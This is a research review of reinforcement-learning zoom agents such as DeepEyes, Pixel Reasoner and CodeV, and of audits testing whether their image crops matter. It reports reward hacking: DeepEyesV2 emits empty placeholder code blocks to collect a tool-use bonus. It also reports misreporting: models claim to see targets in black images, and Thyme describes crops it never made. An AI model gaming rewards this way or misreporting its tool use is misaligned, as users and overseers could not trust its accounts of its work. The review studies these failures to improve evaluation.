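- **Steps 0 to 20.** The model zoomed more and more often, but its boxes matched the targets poorly. Its responses first grew longer and then, between steps 8 and 20, became much shorter.
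- **Steps 20 to 45.** The model zoomed very frequently and wrote longer responses again. Its boxes improved, and so did its accuracy.
- **Steps 45 to 80.** The number of zooms and the length of the responses fell, while accuracy and the match between boxes and targets stayed high.

The model's improvement at placing boxes is the best evidence that the conditional bonus taught it something about zooming. The reward has no term for box placement, so the model must have learned to place boxes better because good crops led to right answers more often. If it had ignored every crop from the start, the reward would not have favored better boxes.

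Zheng and colleagues interpret the fall in the number of zooms in the last stage as selective zooming, in which the model calls the tool only when needed. But a rollout earns the same bonus for one zoom as for six, so a model could also cut its calls to one per question and keep the whole bonus. A later audit in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is closer to what happened. It found that DeepEyes zoomed on more than 94% of questions and often reported seeing the target in crops that missed it.

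### Comparing the two bonuses

Zheng and colleagues also trained one version without a bonus and another with an unconditional bonus for calling the tool. They included the untrained model's scores for comparison.

| Reward | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| No bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Call bonus | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Conditional bonus | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

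Without a bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. With the call bonus, it kept zooming at a low, steady level. With the conditional bonus, it gradually zoomed more and wrote more informative responses. Zheng and colleagues conclude that rewarding the action alone is not enough and that the reward must depend on success.

On HR-Bench 4K, the model with the conditional bonus beat the model without a bonus by almost 22 points. The crops don't explain all of this gap, because the model without a bonus scored 53.4%, 15 points below the untrained model. A model that stopped zooming should do about as well as it did before it learned to zoom, so something else must have damaged its performance. A version that Zheng and colleagues trained on the same data with only text reasoning scored 75.4%, so training without crops doesn't normally have this effect.

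The cause is unclear. The same damaged model gained 16 points on V\*, so it had kept its general ability to answer questions about images. Zheng and colleagues mention that training was unstable in their early attempts, when the model was reluctant to zoom and often chose poor regions. Instability could explain the low score, but they don't connect it to this run. The low score makes the bonus look more valuable than it probably is.

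The comparison between the two bonuses is more informative, because both versions kept zooming and neither fell below the untrained model. The conditional bonus was better by 2.7 points on V\* (five questions), 3.0 on HR-Bench 4K and 0.8 on HR-Bench 8K. HR-Bench has only 200 images, so the sampling error for one score is about three points. Its two versions also use the same images, so their results don't count as separate confirmations. The condition probably helped a little, but it isn't clear from these results by how much.

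The two bonuses also become equivalent once the model zooms in every rollout, because training with the original GRPO then proceeds as if only correct answers were rewarded. A call bonus adds the same amount to every reward in the group, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean. A conditional bonus multiplies the reward for every right answer by the same factor, and the original GRPO removes that factor by dividing by the standard deviation. Any lasting difference between the two bonuses must come from the period when only some rollouts zoomed.

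### Right answers after useless crops

The conditional bonus requires a correct answer but not a relevant crop. Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for the bakery question, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a conditional bonus of 0.5. Four rollouts answer correctly without zooming. The other four zoom, and three of them answer correctly, but two of those three crop the awning next door instead of the sign.

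| What the model does | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "green" without zooming | 4 | 1 | −0.0625 |
| Zooms on the sign and answers "green" | 1 | 1.5 | +0.4375 |
| Zooms on the awning and still answers "green" | 2 | 1.5 | +0.4375 |
| Zooms and answers "blue" | 1 | 0 | −1.0625 |

The mean reward is 1.0625. All three correct rollouts with a zoom get the same advantage, so training reinforces the two useless crops as strongly as the useful one. The direct answers are all correct but score below the mean, so training makes them less likely. Only three of the four rollouts with a zoom are correct, yet their average advantage is +0.0625, compared with −0.0625 for the direct answers. Without the bonus, the average would be −0.125 for zooming and +0.125 for answering directly.

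The effect is larger with Relax's weights. The mean score would be 1.15, and a correct direct answer would get an advantage of −0.35, compared with +0.85 for a correct answer after any zoom.

Easy questions strengthen the habit further. If all eight answers are right and half the rollouts zoomed, the model would learn nothing from a reward for correctness alone. With a conditional bonus of 0.5, the zooming rollouts score 0.25 above the group's average and the direct ones 0.25 below, so the model can learn only to call the tool when it doesn't need to. Zheng and colleagues removed questions that the base model always answered correctly, but only before training, and other questions can become easy as the model improves.

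Whether the model also learns to read its crops depends on the questions. Suppose it is right with probability r when it zooms and reads the crop, and with probability a when it zooms but relies on the full photograph. With a conditional bonus, reading the crop earns more on average by:

(1 + b) × (r − a)

If the sign is illegible in the full photograph, r is much higher than a, and the model has a strong incentive to read the crop. The conditional bonus has an advantage here over the call bonus, which adds the same amount whether or not the model reads the crop and so leaves the difference at r − a. If the sign is easy to read in the full photograph, r and a are nearly equal, and the conditional bonus gives the model almost no reason to look at the crop.

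If the model often crops the wrong place, r can be lower than a. In Zheng and colleagues' awning case, the model gave up a correct guess because of a misplaced crop. If it had ignored the crop, it would have earned both the reward for a right answer and the bonus. On questions like this, a model earns more reward by zooming and then ignoring the result.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that DeepEyes still takes shortcuts, including thin reasoning and inaccurate localisation of targets. They attribute these to the limited abilities of the 7-billion-parameter base model. That may be partly right, but a stronger base model would answer more questions from the full photograph, and on those questions the bonus would still reward useless crops. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* points to the reward itself, saying that it gives no guidance on which tools to call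 or how to combine them. Its method trains first with tool-specific rewards and then on answer accuracy alone.

*Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) used both bonuses as baselines, with a stricter limit on calls for the conditional one. The software stopped generating after one tool call, and a rollout that attempted several calls earned nothing. The model learned to zoom exactly once per question, so its call rate did not indicate which questions needed a zoom.

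The same paper tried several sizes of the conditional bonus. At each size, the model scored higher with the tool than without it. This could mean that the crops helped, or that a model with a fixed habit of zooming does worse when it has to answer without the tool.

### Empty code blocks

The clearest case of a model exploiting the conditional bonus comes from the group that invented the bonus. In *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced the zoom tool with Python code that the model could write and run to crop images, measure, calculate or draw. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL directly with reinforcement learning. Early on, the model occasionally tried to write code, but much of it was faulty, and the model gradually returned to short reasoning followed by a direct answer.

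The researchers then added the DeepEyes bonus. At first the model began to produce correct code that ran, but as training continued it settled on exactly one block of code per question. That block usually contained only placeholder comments, with no cropping or calculation. The model could still earn the bonus whenever it reached the right answer by other means.

Counting returned images would have prevented this trick, because a block of comments returns none. With only slightly more effort, though, the model could still have earned the same bonus by cropping an arbitrary corner of the photograph once per question. The placeholder comments are easy to recognise in a log, but an irrelevant crop followed by a right answer looks much like normal tool use.

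One block was enough to earn the full reward for using the tool, as a single tool call was in the Qwen team's early experiments.

Hong and colleagues dropped the bonus from their final method. For the cold start, they trained the model on rollouts from stronger models, keeping only those with correct answers and code that ran without errors. For reinforcement learning, they chose questions that Qwen2.5-VL rarely answered correctly without tools but could solve with them, and they rewarded only accuracy and format. The model continued to use its tools, mostly cropping images for perception questions and doing calculations for mathematical ones. The choice of questions is a plausible reason why its tool use didn't collapse the way it did in Su and colleagues' model without a bonus.

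## Testing whether the crop was used

Researchers have tested separately whether the crop contains the target, whether the answer changes when a different crop replaces it, and whether the model describes the crop correctly. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. CodeV, the agent that crops by writing Python code, did best in an audit of where models crop, but in a later audit, for most of the crops that showed the target, it answered that the target was not visible.

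### Does the crop contain the target?

Hou and colleagues checked the crops in rollouts that ended in correct answers on V\*. They showed GPT-4o the question and one crop at a time, and asked whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned. A rollout passed if at least one of its crops did. The pass rate was 57% for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel Reasoner. By this measure, both models often answered correctly without a crop of what the question was about.

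CodeV, which the same team trained, did better. It gave a correct answer and made a crop that passed on 68.0% of all V\* questions. It answered 84.8% of the questions correctly, so about 80% of its correct answers had a passing crop. The comparison favours CodeV because its training rewarded crops that a second model judged to be useful evidence, which is close to what the audit measures.

The audit also covered Thyme, another open agent that crops by writing code. Thyme answered 82.7% of V\* questions correctly, but only 7.0% had both a correct answer and a passing crop. The researchers read its rollouts and found that fewer than 10% called a visual tool, so the 7.0% figure is low mostly because Thyme rarely called a tool. Thyme often reasoned about a "cropped image" without having run any code to make one, so someone who read only its reasoning would have thought it was zooming.

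In principle, the audit is lenient. If the question is whether the bakery sign is left or right of a bicycle, a crop of the bicycle alone passes. A crop of a different sign can pass too, because GPT-4o doesn't have the right sign's location. But GPT-4o can also miss a small object that is in the crop. On HR-Bench 8K, DeepEyes answered 69.1% of questions correctly, but only 6.7% of questions had both a correct answer and a passing crop.

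Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o for two stricter checks in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*. To test relevance, they gave it the question, the crops and the model's answer, and had it judge whether the crops supported everything in the answer. To test sufficiency, they gave it only the question, the crops and their coordinates, and counted the crops as sufficient if it answered the question correctly. They ran each check five times and took the majority verdict. They included rollouts with wrong answers as well as right ones, but left out those without a crop.

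| V\* questions | DeepEyes: relevant | DeepEyes: sufficient | Pixel Reasoner: relevant | Pixel Reasoner: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About an object's attribute | 75.7% | 85.4% | 35.1% | 45.0% |
| About relative position | 10.5% | 19.4% | 12.5% | 34.7% |
| All | 50.0% | 59.4% | 26.2% | 41.0% |

The overall scores combine two kinds of question with very different results. DeepEyes made about one crop per question, and it covered less than 1% of the image on average. A crop that small can show one object well but will rarely show two. If a question asks where a bicycle is relative to a sign, a model can zoom in on the bicycle and find the sign in the full image, so low scores on position questions are weak evidence of bad zooming. On attribute questions, where one good crop is enough, DeepEyes usually made one. Pixel Reasoner's crops covered about 10% of the image and often included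 a lot of irrelevant content.

Liu and colleagues also labelled all the V\* rollouts by hand. Their labels agreed with GPT-4o's about 90% of the time. They rated Pixel Reasoner's crops relevant in 37% of cases, compared with 26% for GPT-4o, and DeepEyes's crops relevant in 54%, compared with 50%. The gap between the two models was therefore 17 percentage points in the human labels and 24 in GPT-4o's.

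The stricter checks also suggest that the lowest numbers from the CodeV audit may be too low. A crop that is enough to answer a question must show something the question mentions, so the audit's lenient check should pass at least as many crops as the sufficiency check. On HR-Bench 8K, it passed far fewer than the 26% of DeepEyes's crops that Liu and colleagues judged sufficient, a figure nearly matched by people who labelled a sample by hand. Differences in how the two teams ran the model could explain some of the gap, but the judge in the CodeV audit probably missed many small targets.

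A human check by Zhao and colleagues also supports this. In a sample of first crops on V\*, annotators found the target in 66% of DeepEyes's, 52% of Pixel Reasoner's and 68% of CodeV's, so CodeV has almost no lead over DeepEyes on this measure. The CodeV audit instead counted a rollout as passing if any crop passed, which gives a model that tries again after a first crop a better chance of passing. The annotators' sample was small, though, and included wrong answers.

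### Crops against expert boxes

Instead of asking a second model, researchers can compare the crop with a box that a person has drawn. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this purpose, ViEBench, with 200 multiple-choice questions about high-resolution images of shops, streets, industrial sites and daily life. Annotators drew a box around the smallest region needed to answer each question, and senior reviewers checked it. Half the questions only require seeing a detail, and for these the box covers 0.32% of the image on average. The other half also require background knowledge or several steps of reasoning.

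A crop counted as well placed if it covered more than half of the expert's box, or if more than half of the crop lay inside the box. The table shows the results for the questions about details. The last two columns split the correct answers by where the model cropped, with small differences from rounding.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct, crop well placed | Correct, crop not well placed |
|---|---|---|---|
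| DeepEyes | 79% | 41% | 38% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 77% | 54% | 24% |
| Mini-o3 | 73% | 65% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% | 66% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 81% | 71% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73% | 62% | 11% |

Accuracy was a poor indicator of where the models cropped. DeepEyes had the second-highest accuracy, but almost half of its correct answers came without a well-placed crop. For Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models, between 11% and 15% of correct answers did. The largest Qwen3-VL model placed its crops no better than the one with 8 billion parameters, although with 100 questions per half, differences of a few points mean little.

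A crop of the entire photograph counts as well placed because it covers all of the expert's box, even though it enlarges nothing. This helps models that make large crops and probably explains why Pixel Reasoner does better here than in the other audits. The figures for Thyme are also inconsistent, since it reportedly placed its crops well on 38% of these questions but zoomed on only 16%.

Well-placed crops were less likely to lead to correct answers on the questions that need reasoning. Mini-o3 placed its crops well on 78% of questions in both halves, but its accuracy fell from 73% on the other half to 58% on the reasoning half. On 28% of the reasoning questions, it had a well-placed crop and still answered wrongly. In one of the paper's examples, Pixel Reasoner cropped exactly the right child but then wrote that the child was sitting, though the child was standing.

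All of these checks evaluate the crop, not how the model used it. They can detect answers that no crop supports, but they miss perfunctory calls that return a good crop.

### Does the answer depend on the crop?

To find those calls, researchers change the crop and check whether the answer changes. Liu and colleagues let each model finish its rollout, then replaced the crops with other regions of the same image. They chose each new region by randomly moving and resizing the original box until the two barely overlapped. They left the model's written reasoning unchanged and had the model produce a new final answer.

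For comparison, the researchers also kept the crops and changed the model's written reasoning. GPT-4o inserted one mistake, such as a wrong colour, and repeated it wherever that detail came up.

| Change in V\* accuracy, in points | DeepEyes | Pixel Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong crops, original text | −1.05 | −1.64 |
| Original crops, one mistake in the text | −13.09 | −8.20 |

With wrong crops, DeepEyes answered a net two fewer of 191 questions correctly, and Pixel Reasoner a net three fewer of 183. The published significance tests imply that these net figures don't hide many changes that cancel out. For DeepEyes, four answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. For Pixel Reasoner, four went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. Neither model's drop is distinguishable from no effect, but the effect of the text is distinguishable for both. Replacing the crops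 with random noise or masking the target inside them also made almost no difference. On HR-Bench, wrong crops changed both models' accuracy by less than one point.

Keeping the text fixed makes this weaker evidence that the models ignored their crops than it appears. Suppose a model reads the bakery sign from its crop and writes, "The sign is green with white letters." If a researcher then replaces the crop with a patch of sky but keeps that sentence, the model can still answer "green" from its own text, and it would look as if it had never needed the crop.

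The comparison with the text is also uneven. A wrong crop, such as a patch of sky, usually just removes evidence, whereas GPT-4o wrote each mistake in the text to support one of the wrong options, for example by saying that the sign is blue. Liu and colleagues describe the experiment as a diagnostic probe, not a strict identification of causes. The large effect of the text shows that the models' answers follow their written reasoning, but not where that reasoning came from.

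### Swapping crops during the rollout

Swapping the crop as soon as the tool returns it avoids this problem, because the model writes everything afterwards without having seen the real crop. Hou and colleagues did this on V\*, replacing the crop with a masked crop, random noise, a different part of the photograph, or no image at all, and counted how often the model's behaviour changed.

DeepEyes changed its final answer in about 5% of cases and Pixel Reasoner in 1% to 4%, depending on the replacement. DeepEyes's written reasoning changed in only 3% to 6% of cases, so it nearly always wrote the same thing whether it saw noise or its real crop. For this model, keeping the text fixed doesn't fully explain the small effect in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

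The reason seems to be that DeepEyes usually settles on an answer before it receives the crop. Zhao and colleagues found that on 88% of V\* questions, it stated or clearly implied an answer in its first turn, before calling the tool. Its final answer was the same in 95% of those cases. For example, when asked about the colour of a cart, it wrote before zooming in that the cart was green, that it could see the green body and handles, and that the correct option was therefore D.

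This doesn't explain the other two models. Pixel Reasoner gave an answer before its first crop on only 22% of questions, and CodeV on 8%. CodeV also responded very differently to the swaps. Its reasoning changed in 79% to 90% of cases, and it often tried another crop, but its final answer changed in only 8% to 10%. According to Hou and colleagues, it often switched to reasoning in text alone or just answered. They conclude that CodeV relies on its crops, which is fair as a description of its reasoning, but most of its answers didn't depend on them.

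In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026), Wang, Peng and colleagues ran a similar experiment on more models. Each time a model called the tool, it received a crop of the same shape from a random place in the image. This table gives V\* accuracy with real and random crops, and how often the models used all their permitted calls when the crops were random.

| Model | Real crops | Random crops | Reached the call limit |
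|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

Accuracy hardly changed for the first three models, although Thyme may simply have made few calls. It fell by between 48 and 64 points for the Qwen3-VL models and Mini-o3. Therefore, not all zoom agents use the tool perfunctorily. Perfunctory use can also vary within a single model. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, a broader set of questions about high-resolution images, random crops lowered Pixel Reasoner's accuracy by 15 points, from 64.4% to 49.3%.

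However, the size of the large drops is misleading. Mini-o3's 23.6% is well below the 36% that random guessing gets on V\*, because many of its rollouts ended without an answer. The model often wrote that the crop didn't match its request and asked for another, which was also random, until it ran out of calls. When Wang and colleagues forced the models to answer at that point, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below the level with real crops. The drop therefore comes from both the missing evidence and the model's failure to finish its search. It shows that the model looks at its crops, but not how many of its original answers needed them.

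### The full photograph as a fallback

A small effect is also ambiguous, because the model still has the original photograph. If a researcher replaces the crop with a patch of sky, a model that normally reads the bakery sign's colour from the crop can still answer "green" by using the photograph, provided the sign is legible there. The swap then makes the call look perfunctory, even though it was only redundant.

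Swapping the crop can reveal reliance on it only for questions the model can't answer from the photograph alone. If a benchmark has few such questions, the average effect will be small even for a model that reads every crop. This matters a great deal on V\*, where DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner answer most questions correctly without the tool.

Wang and colleagues partly got around this by measuring the model's confidence before and after each call. They stopped the model at a given point, made it begin its answer, and read off the probabilities of the multiple-choice options:

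confidence gap = probability of the right option − probability of the most likely wrong option

The gap runs from −1 to 1. They measured it before the call, again after the real crop, and again after a random crop in the same place in the rollout. The contribution of what the crop shows is then:

visual evidence gain = gap after the real crop − gap after the random crop

The text is identical in both cases, so comparing them cancels out any confidence the model gains merely from making the call. For DeepEyes, the gap grew on average by 0.41 after a real crop and by 0.36 after a random one, so nearly all of the added confidence came without relevant evidence. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap grew by 0.20 after a real crop and hardly at all after a random one.

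The researchers then separated the calls by the model's confidence beforehand. The gap was already above 0.95 before 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls and 37% of DeepEyes's, so even a perfect crop could add almost nothing in those cases. On the remaining calls, the average visual evidence gain was 0.55 for Qwen3-VL-8B but only 0.10 for DeepEyes. Qwen3-VL-8B often zoomed when it was already confident, but its crops mattered a lot when it wasn't. DeepEyes gained little from its crops even when it was not confident, so the full photograph alone is unlikely to explain its small response to swaps.

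Wang and colleagues also sorted whole rollouts into groups. One group, "Calling Without Looking", contained 73% of DeepEyes's V\* rollouts and 71% of Qwen3-VL-8B's, compared with 35% of Mini-o3's. A rollout is in this group if the model was already sure before its first call, or if none of its crops raised the gap by at least 0.01 more than a random crop did. Many of Qwen3-VL-8B's rollouts are in the group because the model was already sure, which is closer to redundant zooming than to ignoring the crop. The group also includes rollouts where the crop misled the model. If a crop of the blue awning makes the model less confident in "green", the gain is negative and the rollout counts as not looking, even though the crop had a large effect.

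### Training without any crops

Swapping in a nonsensical crop may also confuse a model that has always received sensible ones, so a drop in accuracy can reflect confusion as well as lost evidence. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* by removing the crops from training too. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 example rollouts with tool calls. One version received the returned images as usual. The other, in both training and testing, received a short line of text saying that the image had been skipped.

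The two versions did about equally well. On V\*, the version with images scored 78.5% and the version without them 78.0%, a difference of one question. Averaged over six benchmarks, the version without images scored 1.4 points higher. Shao and colleagues conclude that the returned image is redundant and that the useful part of a tool call is the text the model writes when making it, such as the description of the target and the coordinates of the box.

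The paper's own baseline suggests that removing the crops did no harm because training had never taught the model to benefit from zooming. The original Qwen2.5-VL, answering directly without any tool, scored 80.6% on V\*, higher than either trained version, and it also beat the version with images on both forms of HR-Bench. Reinforcement learning might have produced a better zoom agent to compare, but the version with images stopped calling the tool within 300 steps, while the version without them was still calling it in about 75% of cases at the end. The experiment shows that models can imitate tool use without benefiting from the images. It provides little evidence about models like Mini-o3, which do much worse when their crops are wrong.

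Closed models are harder to examine. Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 on ViEBench but could score only its answers, because they had no access to its crops. Wang and colleagues could not audit o3 or o4-mini because OpenAI doesn't let users replace the crops these models make while reasoning or see the probabilities needed to measure confidence. But a developer who connects a closed model to their own zoom tool controls what the tool returns, and so could swap the crops.

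### Does the model read the crop accurately?

Zhao and colleagues tested the more basic question of whether a model can tell if the target is in the crop. V\* includes the location of each target, so they could choose crops that were known to contain it or not. They stopped each rollout at the first tool call and returned either a crop centred on the target or an image without it: a random part of the photograph, a plain grey image or a plain black one. The model then wrote its next turn, and a second model judged whether that turn described the target as visible.

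| | DeepEyes | Pixel Reasoner | CodeV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied a target that was there | 1.6% | 2.3% | 87.9% |
| Reported an absent target in a random crop | 98.8% | 56.9% | 0.7% |
| Reported an absent target in a grey image | 97.6% | 95.3% | 0.5% |
| Reported an absent target in a black image | 98.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Right overall, target crops and random crops | 50.0% | 70.8% | 55.2% |

DeepEyes almost always claimed to see the target, and a model that always did so would be right half the time. When shown a black rectangle, it typically responded as though the bakery sign were there. CodeV almost always denied seeing the target, whatever the crop showed. A user can learn little about what is in the crop from either model's statements. High accuracy is possible on this test, since a model that Zhao and colleagues trained was right 94.5% of the time.

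Oddly, Pixel Reasoner recognised a random piece of the photograph as wrong much more often than it did a black image. This may be because many of its cold-start training examples contained a crop of the wrong place followed by a correction, while presumably none contained a blank image. But when its own first crop missed the target, Pixel Reasoner still reported seeing the target 92% of the time, perhaps because its own misses look more plausible than random crops.

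CodeV's result is the most surprising, given how well it did in its own team's audit. The two findings are compatible because CodeV's training rewarded it for producing relevant crops, and the model that gave this reward wasn't shown what CodeV wrote about them. CodeV could therefore learn to crop the right place without learning to recognise what the crop contained. It zoomed again after 76% of wrong crops, but it also rejected most of the good ones, so zooming again isn't evidence that it had detected a mistake.

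However, Hou and colleagues report that CodeV mostly made a single call on V\*, which is hard to reconcile with the other team's account of a model that rejects most good crops and tries again. CodeV's behaviour may depend on the prompt or other settings, so the 87.9% figure needs confirmation from another team.

The judging seems sound. Four annotators labelled 672 responses without knowing which model had written them, and on the replaced images they agreed with the automatic judge 95.6% of the time. The judge was less reliable at deciding whether a model's own crop contained the target, so the researchers put more weight on the images they had chosen.

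### How DeepEyes stopped checking its crops

Zhao and colleagues also repeated DeepEyes's training with its released code and tested the model every ten steps. At the start, it reported the target in about 75% of crops that contained it and 51.7% of those that didn't. That is poor, but the 24-point difference means its reports gave some information about whether the target was there. By the end, it reported the target in 100% of crops, whether or not they contained it. Over the same 80 steps, its accuracy on V\* rose both with and without the tool.

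This fits the conditional bonus, which gives the model no extra reward for noticing that a crop missed the target. Also, once the model places its boxes reasonably well, its claim to see the target is usually true. Training can therefore improve a model's crops while making its descriptions of them worthless.

The replication doesn't prove that the bonus was the cause, because it was a single run and the researchers didn't compare it with one that differed only in the reward. They put more of the blame on training questions the model could answer without zooming. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the bonus rewards useless crops mainly on those questions.

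The recognition test covers only the first response after the first crop, and a model that misreads that crop may still recover and answer correctly. The test also checks only whether the model recognises that the target is present, so a model that finds the green sign but calls it blue passes. Pixel Reasoner would also pass despite its mistake about the sitting child.

When DeepEyes writes that the sign is visible and green, it may be describing the original photograph, where the sign is visible, rather than misreading the crop. The statement still misleads the user, because it comes directly after the crop and appears to describe it. But the error may lie in what the model looks at, not in its ability to see. Zhao and colleagues found that only 0.7% of DeepEyes's attention went to the crop while it wrote this response. Attention is at best a rough guide to whether a model used its crop,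 since CodeV's figure was only 1.1% even though its reasoning usually changed when its crops did.

### What each test can and cannot show

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A second model or an expert's box checks the crop (Hou, Liu, Li and their colleagues) | That no crop supports the answer | Whether the model used a good crop; whether a poor score on a two-object question reflects bad zooming |
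| Researchers swap the crop but keep the written reasoning (Liu and colleagues) | Whether the final answer follows the crop or the text when they disagree | Whether the text itself came from the crop |
| Researchers swap the crop during the rollout (Hou, Wang and their colleagues) | Whether the model's later reasoning, calls and answer respond to the crop | Whether an unchanged answer means that the model ignored the crop or fell back on the photograph; how much of a large drop comes from lost evidence |
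| Researchers compare confidence after a real and a random crop (Wang and colleagues) | How much the content of one crop adds, and whether the model was already sure | Anything about closed models that hide their probabilities |
| Researchers train a model without returned images (Shao and colleagues) | Whether that training produced any benefit from the images | Whether a better zoom agent would need them |
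| Researchers choose the crop and check what the model says about it (Zhao and colleagues) | Whether the model knows if the target is in the crop | Whether it reads the target's details correctly; whether its final answer relies on the crop |

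## How much of the accuracy comes from the tool

Zoom agents usually score well above their base models. For DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and CodeV, most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning making the model better at answering from the full image, though papers on zoom agents often credit the zooming. When these trained agents are tested without the tool, their scores usually change by less than 3 points. Qwen3-VL, however, loses several points without the tool, both before and after further training.

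### Testing each checkpoint twice

Ma and colleagues made this comparison throughout training. They tested 21 checkpoints (saved copies of the model, starting with the untrained one) for each of two base models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Each checkpoint answered the questions in six benchmarks twice: V\*, both versions of HR-Bench and the three splits of VisualProbe. In one test the prompt described the zoom tool and the model could call it, which gives the tool-available accuracy. In the other the prompt didn't mention a tool, which gives the tool-free accuracy. The difference between the two is the gap, and any improvement splits into two parts:

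change in tool-available accuracy = change in tool-free accuracy + change in the gap

The tool-free prompt leaves out the description of the tool, which affects the comparison. When the researchers kept the description but blocked the calls, the untrained Qwen3-VL dropped from 53.0% to 40.0% on average, and Qwen2.5-VL from 48.4% to 42.6%. On V\*, Qwen3-VL scored 90.1% with the tool, 82.7% with the tool-free prompt, and 57.1% with the calls blocked. Using 57.1% as the baseline would make the tool appear to add 33 points, when it added about 7.

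### Fixed and broken answers

A gap of 4 points could mean that the tool fixed four answers in a hundred and broke none, or that it fixed twenty and broke sixteen. To tell these apart, Ma and colleagues sort the questions by whether the model gets them right without the tool, and then by whether it calls the tool when it has one. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool:

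| Without the tool | With the tool, after a call | With the tool, but no call |
|---|---|---|
| 40 wrong | 6 become right | 2 become right |
| 60 right | 3 become wrong | 1 becomes wrong |

The gap is 6 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 4, so the model scores 64% with the tool. The changes in the last column happen without any zooming. Adding the tool's description to the prompt can distract the model or lead it to write a different answer.

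Each of the four numbers is the product of three rates. The 6 could arise like this:

40% of questions wrong without the tool × 60% of those get a call × 25% of those calls lead to a right answer = 6%

Suppose training raises the tool-free accuracy to 80%, while the model still calls the tool on 60% of its failures and still succeeds with 25% of those calls. The tool now fixes only 3 questions in 100. The model is no worse at zooming, but the tool's contribution has halved because there are fewer failures left to fix.

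### What the two base models learned

Ma and colleagues report these average scores on the six benchmarks, before and after training:

| | Tool-free accuracy | Tool-available accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4% → 63.4% | 42.2% → 65.4% | −6.2 → +2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0% → 69.3% | 61.2% → 74.2% | +8.2 → +4.9 |

Training raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 23.2 points with the tool and by 15.0 points without it. Of the 8.2-point difference, 6.2 points only made up for the untrained model's lower accuracy when it had the tool. The trained model scored the remaining 2.0 points higher with the tool than without it, but even this benefit is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (63–68% with the tool and 61–66% without it).

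Most of the handicap came from the tool's description, since the untrained model scored about the same whether it could call the tool (42.2%) or only read its description (42.6%). Much of the apparent improvement in tool use after training therefore came from the model becoming less distracted by the tool.

Qwen3-VL benefited from the tool before training. Training reduced this benefit because it raised accuracy by 16.3 points without the tool and by 13.0 points with the tool available.

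Ma and colleagues attribute 0.30 of the total change in Qwen2.5-VL to the tool, and 0.22 in Qwen3-VL. They added up the size of each kind of change over the whole of training, counting rises and falls alike. The 0.22 for Qwen3-VL therefore mostly measures a shrinking gap, and does not mean that the tool produced 22% of that model's improvement. The margins are also wide, at 0.20 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.10 to 0.31 for Qwen3-VL.

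The success rates of individual calls show more clearly what changed:

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke an answer the model got right without the tool | 40% → 4% | 16% → 7% |
| Calls that fixed an answer the model got wrong without the tool | 10% → 13% | 41% → 37% |

Both models became much less likely to lose a right answer by zooming, but neither clearly got better at fixing a wrong one, since the changes in the second row are within the margin of error. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to avoid being harmed by the tool but did not master it.

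A model could get the same result by ignoring its crops, because a crop it ignores can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. It could also get that result by cropping better or by reading misleading crops more carefully, and these figures don't show which happened.

The flat success rate in the second row could hide progress, because it covers a changing set of questions. As the model improves, the questions it still fails without the tool are harder. The researchers therefore followed the questions that the untrained model had failed. Tool calls on those questions became much more successful, but the model could now also answer many of them without the tool. Calls hardly improved on the ones it still couldn't answer without the tool. Those are the hardest questions, so some progress may still be hidden.

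There was plenty of room for improvement. In the errors the researchers labelled by hand, Qwen2.5-VL often failed to zoom when it should have, or cropped the wrong place.

### Training without the tool

Practice with the zoom tool might itself teach a model to see small details in the full image. In that case some of the tool-free improvement would belong to the tool after all. Ma and colleagues tested this by repeating the training with no tool. The tool-free accuracy came out almost the same: 64.4% without the tool in training and 63.6% with it for Qwen2.5-VL, and 67.8% and 68.1% for Qwen3-VL. (The paper elsewhere gives 69.3% for the last of these, so differences of a point mean little.)

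On these questions, the models' improvement at reading the full image didn't come from practice at zooming. This may not hold for every task, since on the 3D spatial questions that Kim, Tan and Kim used, early access to the tool seemed to help even after the model had stopped zooming.

The same runs show roughly how much accuracy a developer gains by building a zoom agent. Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4% when it trained and answered without a tool and 65.4% as a zoom agent, a 1-point gain that barely made the tool worth having. Qwen3-VL reached 67.8% without the tool and 74.2% with it, so the tool was clearly worth having for a gain of 6.4 points.

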